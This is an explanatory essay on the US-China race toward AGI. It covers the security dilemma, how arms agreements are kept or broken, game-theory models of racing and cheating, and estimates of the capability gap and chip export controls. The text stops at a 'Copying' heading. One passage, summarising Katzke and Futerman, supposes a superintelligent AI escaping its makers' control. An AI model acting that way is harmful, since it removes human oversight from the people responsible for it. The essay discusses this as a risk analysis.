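# The race to AGI between the United States and China, and whether agreements on advanced AI would be kept

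## What an AGI race is, and what it means to keep an agreement

As of November 2026, the governments of the United States and China are discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They have agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but neither has agreed to slow its development of AI.

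The most ambitious developers in the United States and China aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions vary, so a race to AGI has no agreed finish line, and honest observers could disagree about whether someone has crossed it. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, which is further off. Since September 2026, however, the US government has also used "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of SI may mean only the software already on sale.

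Two countries that both build AI are racing only when each goes faster, or takes less care, because it thinks the other may reach AGI first.

The contest centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Developers make them by training: a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, over and over, until its output fits a vast body of examples. All that adjusting is arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP, and the computing power that developers use to train or run AI goes by the name of compute. The size of a training run is a simple product:

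total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

To use round numbers for illustration, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and working at 40% of that speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs 150 megawatts throughout. A developer who wants ten times the compute in the same 100 days needs ten times as many chips, or better chips, and usually much more electricity. Better methods can get the same result from fewer operations, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Chips and power therefore strongly influence the pace of frontier work, which is why a government that wants to slow a rival tries to restrict the rival's access to chips.

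The United States does this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or other technology to another country. Their effect depends on how far China can get around them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. American rules announced in November 2026 target the rented compute.

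### The security dilemma

Suppose a country fears that a rival will use advanced AI against it, and builds more data centres to protect itself. The rival can see the data centres but not the motive, so it builds more of its own, which the first country takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more and feeling less safe, though neither wanted a fight. The political scientist John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that it is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell equipment for attack from equipment for defence. AI appears to meet the second condition, because the same data centre can train a model to repair faulty software or to break into it.

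In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would need China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. People in both capitals saw his appeal for caution as helping the other side. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and that President Donald Trump called the demands for his government to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson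 warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Amodei did ask for measures to keep China behind, and the Global Times could point to them. In a pure security dilemma, both sides want only to be safe, so reassurance can in principle resolve it. Reassurance can do much less if one side thinks it is safe only when it is ahead, because two countries cannot both be ahead. American officials have expressed roughly this view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

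A country can also race against a rival that isn't racing. American and British scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb in the early 1940s largely because they expected Germany to build one. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, but Allied investigators didn't work this out until late 1944, and by then the American project had its own momentum and continued. To end a race that both countries are running, each needs assurance that the other will stop too. Good intelligence about the rival might be enough to end a one-sided race, if it arrives early and someone acts on it. But a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can become true if the rival notices the other country's effort and starts racing too.

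The United States and China compete in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His claim is about AI in general, so we need other evidence to tell whether the Chinese government is racing to build AGI in particular.

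### Four fates of an agreement

Imagine two rival countries, Arden and Brell, that promise to operate no more than ten large data centres each. Either may leave on six months' notice. Their agreement could end up in any of four ways:

- Kept: Arden and Brell both stay at ten for as long as the agreement lasts.
- Partly kept: Brell stays at ten and adds three more just below the size that counts as large.
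- Secretly broken: Brell builds an eleventh inside a disused mine and reports ten.
- Lawfully left: Brell gives notice, waits six months and builds its eleventh in the open.

Most real agreements are kept only in part. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, treats success as a spectrum and notes that even the ban on chemical weapons, which it counts among the most effective, has violators. It also describes how Germany evaded an earlier ban. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but at Ypres Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed.

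Lawful exit deserves its own category because it is common and breaks no rule. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) recounts. A lawful exit can also follow an alleged violation. For years before leaving the INF Treaty, the United States had accused Russia of violating it.

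States can also break an agreement by accident. Germany and Britain both held back from bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. Then, in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules which states can break by accident are harder to keep. This is a problem for AI, because private companies do most of the frontier work and a system may do things its developer did not intend. A government could be in breach before any of its officials knew.

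### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the agreement causes, compared with what would have happened without it. People often use the one as evidence of the other, and it is poor evidence. Consider three invented countries under the same limit of 100 missiles:

| Missiles it would have built anyway | Missiles it builds under the agreement | Complies? | Effect of the agreement |
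|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | Yes | None |
| 200 | 100 | Yes | 100 fewer |
| 200 | 120 | No | 80 fewer |

The country in the top row complied fully but gave up nothing, while the cheating by the country in the bottom row still left 80 fewer missiles than there would have been without the agreement. A state can easily keep a promise to do what it would have done anyway. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that if states mostly sign agreements that require little of them, high rates of compliance are weak evidence that they would keep a demanding one.

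The 2002 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia comes close to the top row. President George W. Bush had planned to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty, and wrote the cuts into one only after Russia insisted. The Congressional Research Service also judges more broadly that Cold War agreements rarely forced Washington or Moscow to change their planned nuclear forces much.

This comparison has limits. The left-hand column of the table is a guess in every real case, since nobody observes the world without the agreement. Historians fill it in from old plans and budgets, which are unreliable because planners may have padded them for bargaining or trimmed them in expectation of a limit. An agreement can also matter without removing any missiles. The same Cold War negotiations were often among the few channels through which the two governments communicated. Still, for any promise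 about AI, we should ask what the parties would have done without it before we ask whether they kept it.

### Treaties, pledges and spoken understandings

A binding treaty creates duties under international law, but signing one is often not enough to bring it into force. The United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1993, and it never entered into force. A political pledge is a public commitment that the parties do not intend to be law. Pax Silica, an American-led grouping of 26 signatories that want to make AI supply chains less dependent on China, is based on such a pledge. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* (2026) contrasts its non-binding declaration with NATO's treaty of mutual defence. An oral understanding is what leaders tell each other in person. It can occasionally be legally binding, as in 1933, when an international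 court held Norway to its foreign minister's spoken assurance about Greenland. Usually, though, the difficulty is establishing what anyone promised in the first place.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached an understanding of this kind in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and a more general one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control".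 Bessent's version forbids AI to act on its own in major military operations, a rule that Xinhua's version doesn't include. If one army later let an AI system choose its own targets, the two governments would have no text to use in deciding whether it had broken the agreement.

They already have a dispute of that sort over chips. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips through overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the rules violated "understandings" between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

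Informal agreements can also work. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status seems to have little influence on whether arms control succeeds. States have broken binding treaties, while informal limits on missile exports have had some success. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states comply mostly because they fear a rival will respond to a violation in kind. But their evidence is a collection of examples, and states choose between formal and informal agreements according to what is at stake, so the examples cannot show that legal form makes no difference. They also accept that writing an agreement down helps each side know what the other expects.

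### Finding out, and finding out in time

Fear that the other side will respond in kind deters a state from cheating only if the other side can detect the cheating. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether the other side complies. A state can watch from outside with satellites, seismic sensors and similar tools, which diplomats call national technical means, or it can secure the right to on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit facilities the agreement covers. The American-Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s relied on each side's own intelligence, whereas the ban on chemical weapons provides for inspections. Some agreements provide for neither. The ban on anti-personnel mines requires no formal inspections, only openness about destroying stocks. The Shenzhen understanding is even vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of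 military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work in practice.

Inspection carries risks even for a state that keeps the agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe a trade-off in which the openness that proves a state is complying may also show its rival where to strike. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre to be sure that it trains nothing forbidden may also learn how its owner trains everything else. Satellite images avoid that problem but reveal less. Analysts can use them to identify a 150-megawatt site by its buildings and cooling equipment, but not to tell what the chips are calculating.

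Detection must also come early enough to be of use. Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. The others are safe as long as

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheat needs to gain the advantage

Suppose a state that cheats on an agreement needs twelve months to succeed, and its rival takes five months to notice and four more to respond. The rival has three months to spare. If better methods cut the twelve months to six, the response comes three months too late, even if inspectors detect the cheating as quickly as before. A notice period similarly helps when a state leaves the agreement lawfully, because the others can start responding before it leaves.

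### Which promises bear on AI

Many celebrated agreements are a poor guide to AI. Countries lost little military capability by giving up lasers designed to blind people, and the United States never signed the ban on anti-personnel mines. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, but both governments value AI highly. A useful comparison needs rival powers, a technology they valued, and a documented outcome. The set of cases also needs both successes and failures, because selecting only treaties that collapsed would make collapse look more common than it is.

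Four groups of arms agreements meet those conditions: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, the ban on biological weapons, the American and Russian limits on nuclear missiles, and the bans on nuclear testing. Two Chinese promises outside arms control belong with them, one on gases that destroy the ozone layer and one on hacking for commercial gain. The value at stake in both was industrial or commercial, as much of AI's value is. Requiring a documented outcome biases the sample, because a state that cheated and was never caught appears in the archives as having kept its word. Any count of kept promises is therefore an upper bound.

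## What simple models say about racing and cheating

A government deciding whether to race has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to guess the same about it. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be terrible for everyone. These models leave out nearly everything about the United States and China, including their domestic politics, but they are useful for seeing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

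### Why a small lead buys little safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a model that researchers still extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

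A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the other winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can still overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, but its AI would then work with a probability of only about s − Δ, so that is what it can expect from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard can expect s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind only if

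s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without letting the laggard overtake, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. The leader wins in both cases. It would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, and it gives up safety only to stop the laggard from overtaking.

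A government that uses export controls to restrict a rival's access to chips hopes to increase its lead, Δ, which by itself makes the race safer, but the controls may also increase enmity, e. Under this formula, if the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so we can't use the formula to determine which effect is larger.

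Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
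| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting corners could decide the race. Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because weak teams are the ones that gamble and they seldom win a crowded race. If capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

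These results depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that the higher score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is worth a lot. The second, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. If it hurt only the team that caused it, the trailing team would have more reason to stay behind, and the leader could be more careful.

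### Luck, secrecy and large leads

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then in their model

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

They call the number m decisiveness. A state with a net lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m = 1 and 95% of the time if m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the leader's safety returns to Δ/e. Risk generally rises with m, because when m is low, luck will probably decide the race and a state gains little by giving up safety.

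Luck also changes the result about information. A state that learns its rival's capability may compete less hard if the two are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they are nearly level. In the paper's main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They illustrate the danger of openness with the space race, which the United States joined in earnest after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. Both cases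 are weak tests of the model, because the authors picked them to fit it and could only guess at m.

In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter too, because both states run dangerous tests during the race. This makes the race riskier, since a state's precautions slow only that state but protect both. AI seems closer to this version, because a developer in second place can also cause an accident.

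It's also unclear whether a larger lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A country that hopes to make a race safer by pulling far ahead is therefore relying on its rival not being hostile enough to take the risk while behind.

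### Whether winning would be worth it

In the models so far, a state that wins the race without a disaster gets the best possible outcome. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that this holds for superintelligence. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. These beliefs make a race look necessary, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make racing extremely dangerous.

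A country that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. An AI that could overpower a nuclear-armed state would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. They would be most likely to lose control during the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

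Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back, provided that the other does too. They call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, then

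value of holding back = 10q

value of racing = 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. That takes very little trust, so the paper argues that an agreement could survive with imperfect verification.

But the answer depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. A government that trusts its engineers and doesn't expect an attack might well put it above 10. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense because the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the usual case for a race, one of which is that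 some other country is racing or soon will be. The trust dilemma also fits AGI less well than superintelligence, since Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, without being the first to build it.

Other formal work disagrees about which dilemma applies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone is worse off. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so the conclusion nearly restates the assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a disaster that strikes both sides, and still finds that they race however bad it would be, as long as the prize for being first is large enough. For example, a country that is sure its rival will go ahead is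 exposed to the disaster even if it holds back, so its choice affects only the prize. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get both results from one model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 to 1, and can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady speed, g. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving no faster than safety research. What they do depends on how dangerous racing is, which the authors sum up in a single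 hazard rate:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, and either pattern sustains itself.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing sustains itself and unrestricted racing does not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader whose rival always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it keeps racing for a gain of less than 2%. An agreement could do the most good between the cutoffs, where the firms need help to start pacing but have good reason to continue once they start. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

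### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries have agreed to hold back, and one of them considers building AGI in secret. Let mutual restraint be worth 60 to it, successful cheating 100, and cheating that its rival detects 20. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth

100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p

This is more than 60 if p is below 50%. Suppose the government believes that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the other, so successful cheating is worth 400. Cheating is then worth 400 − 380p, which is more than 60 if p is below about 89%. If successful cheating is worth 1,000, the threshold is 96%. A 70% chance of being caught could therefore deter a government that values winning at 100, but not one that values it at 400.

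The belief can have this effect even if it is false. Also, p covers only detection that comes in time for the rival to respond, which is harder if AI training is easy to hide.

Suspicion makes cheating more attractive. A government that values winning at only 100 may think there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is already cheating. If restraint is worth nothing in that case, its expected value falls from 60 to 40. With the other numbers unchanged, cheating is now the better choice if the chance of detection is below 75%, up from 50%. An agreement between two governments that both doubt AGI would be decisive can therefore still fail if each suspects the other thinks it would be.

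Other considerations make cheating less attractive. In each row below, restraint is still worth 60:

| Situation | Value if undetected | Value if detected | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth 100 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| Winning is worth 400 | 400 | 20 | 89% |
| Winning is worth 400, but detection also costs 120 in future cooperation | 400 | −100 | 68% |
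| Undetected cheating wins the 400 one time in ten, and otherwise gains nothing over restraint | 94 | 20 | 46% |
| Winning is worth 400, but undetected cheating carries a 25% risk of a disaster valued at −1,000 | 50 | 20 | Never pays |

Repeated dealings discourage cheating because a government that cheats has more to lose, but they help less when the prize is large. The same loss of 120 would lower the threshold from 50% to 20% if winning were worth only 100. In this example, doubt about the prize deters cheating more than repeated dealings do. A one-in-ten chance of winning 400 tempts a government slightly less than a certain 100.

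Fear of losing control of the AI could be enough to make both governments keep an agreement without inspectors, but only if they share that fear and believe that holding back would prevent the disaster. A government that put the risk at 5% instead of 25% would cheat whenever the chance of detection was below 87%, so a frightened government may think an agreement is secure when a more confident one sees a chance to gain by cheating.

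The threat of a renewed race can also deter cheating. In one arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh study, both firms hold back until one starts racing, and then both race permanently. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. When racing carries a moderate risk of disaster, the firms keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is high enough, they hold back however long the delay is, because a firm that expects racing to end in disaster gains nothing from a head start.

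Faster detection doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm can stop permanently but fears that its rival is irrational and never will. In one example, each firm thinks the other has only about an 8% chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too risky. If the news arrives somewhat faster, each prefers to wait for that proof, so neither stops and they race until disaster. Once the average delay falls below about 0.56, a firm can reasonably stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how better monitoring could undo an agreement between rivals who barely trust each other, unless the improvement is large.

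## American and Chinese competition in AI, 2025–2026

In most of these models, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. Nobody can say how far ahead the United States is in the race to AGI, because nobody knows how much progress is still needed. But researchers can compare the AI models that the two countries have released, and most of their estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones.

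### Why estimates of the gap differ

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government office that tests AI models, found the same gap when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). McGuire may be repeating CAISI's figure, so the two shouldn't count as independent estimates. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a gap of only four months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

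These organisations compared different things:

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open models with closed models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

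Anyone can download an open model and run it, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and sells access. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Alibaba, for example, keeps some of its best models closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore not the same as the gap between China and the United States, although people often treat it that way.

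The choice of tests matters too. CAISI treats models like students who sit the same exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. By this method, DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model looked only two months behind. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one public mathematics contest. On two tests with unpublished questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 78%. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, or accidentally train it on their questions. *How far behind are open models* similarly estimates that public tests understate the gap between open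 and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests run through outside hosting companies can make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because the hosted version may be degraded.

The lag in months also depends on how we measure it, because new models raise scores in jumps and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5, and five if we count from Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's scores and compare the lines. According to Epoch, the best scores rise by about 14 points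 a year. At that rate, the 6.1-point lead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro over Kimi K2.6 equals a little over five months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159, or about nine months of progress, though some of that error probably affects the American scores in the same way.

Percentages can mislead even more. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 3% behind in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's latest model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best. But when both sides do well on a test, the stronger one has little room to show its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a 28% gap in late November on an index that combines many tests, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points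 and the leading Chinese model at 47. The article also suggests that China could fall nine months behind, but this is a journalist's estimate, not a measurement.

Estimates of the gap in hacking ability can quickly become outdated. The British institute found that the gap, which was six to ten months in 2025, had narrowed after the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. It warned that this result didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps that two newer American models had just made. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, didn't match them. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking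 gap at six to seven months.

Most of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Those models may matter most in a race to AGI, because a company can use them to speed up its own research before anyone outside has seen them.

### Compute and money

The gap in compute is much wider. McGuire says that in 2026 China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms. That figure counts only the chips that China makes, but Chinese companies also use American chips that they buy, rent abroad or smuggle. The Institute for Progress forecasts that rented and smuggled chips will supply about 40% of China's advanced compute at the end of 2027, so the 2% figure understates what Chinese developers can use.

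Chinese developers have also trained capable models with relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though it labels the figure speculative. Its estimate for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released six months later, is 5.8 × 10²⁴. If both are right, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. A follower can use methods that the leader had to discover, and may copy some of the leader's results. But developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers, and efficient training helps less with those.

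Spending is similarly lopsided. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. Not all of the American money is for AI, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

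The American government treats this build-out as part of a contest. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Trump has kept supporting data centres while politicians in both parties have backed away from them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Rivalry with China may have brought some of the investment forward. Nobody appears to have measured how much, which would be hard because the companies also expect to profit from the data centres and would have built many of them even if China had no AI industry.

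### Chip sales and export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said he would make an exception for the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the conditions set in January limited shipments to China to half the quantity Nvidia sold to American customers, required an independent tester in the United States to check the chips, and imposed a 25% US tariff as the chips passed through the country. Officials hoped that limited sales would slow China's push to make its own chips without giving away the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

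Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May 2026, but that they pulled back after guidance from their government. Several large internet companies still obtained about 10,000 chips each, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But around 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

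On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, it didn't explain why. It also hasn't said whether the halt is permanent. Washington still doesn't allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

A day earlier, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that forecast is roughly right, Chinese demand for rented chips was far larger than the legal trade in H200s. Nvidia replied that it had enough other customers to make up the loss.

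The evidence that export controls slow China is mostly testimony. Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI, according to McGuire, and Reuters reported in November that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average during years of controls, which could mean either that the controls kept China from catching up or that they made little difference. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months, but nobody has tried such a policy.

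Export controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips. Chinese firms intensified that work after 2022, and DeepSeek is now moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's. The controls can't be the only cause, since Beijing was already trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips in the 2010s. But the H200 episode suggests that their effect is hard to reverse, because once the United States had shown it could cut off the supply, offering to sell again did not persuade Beijing to rely on American chips.

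### Copying

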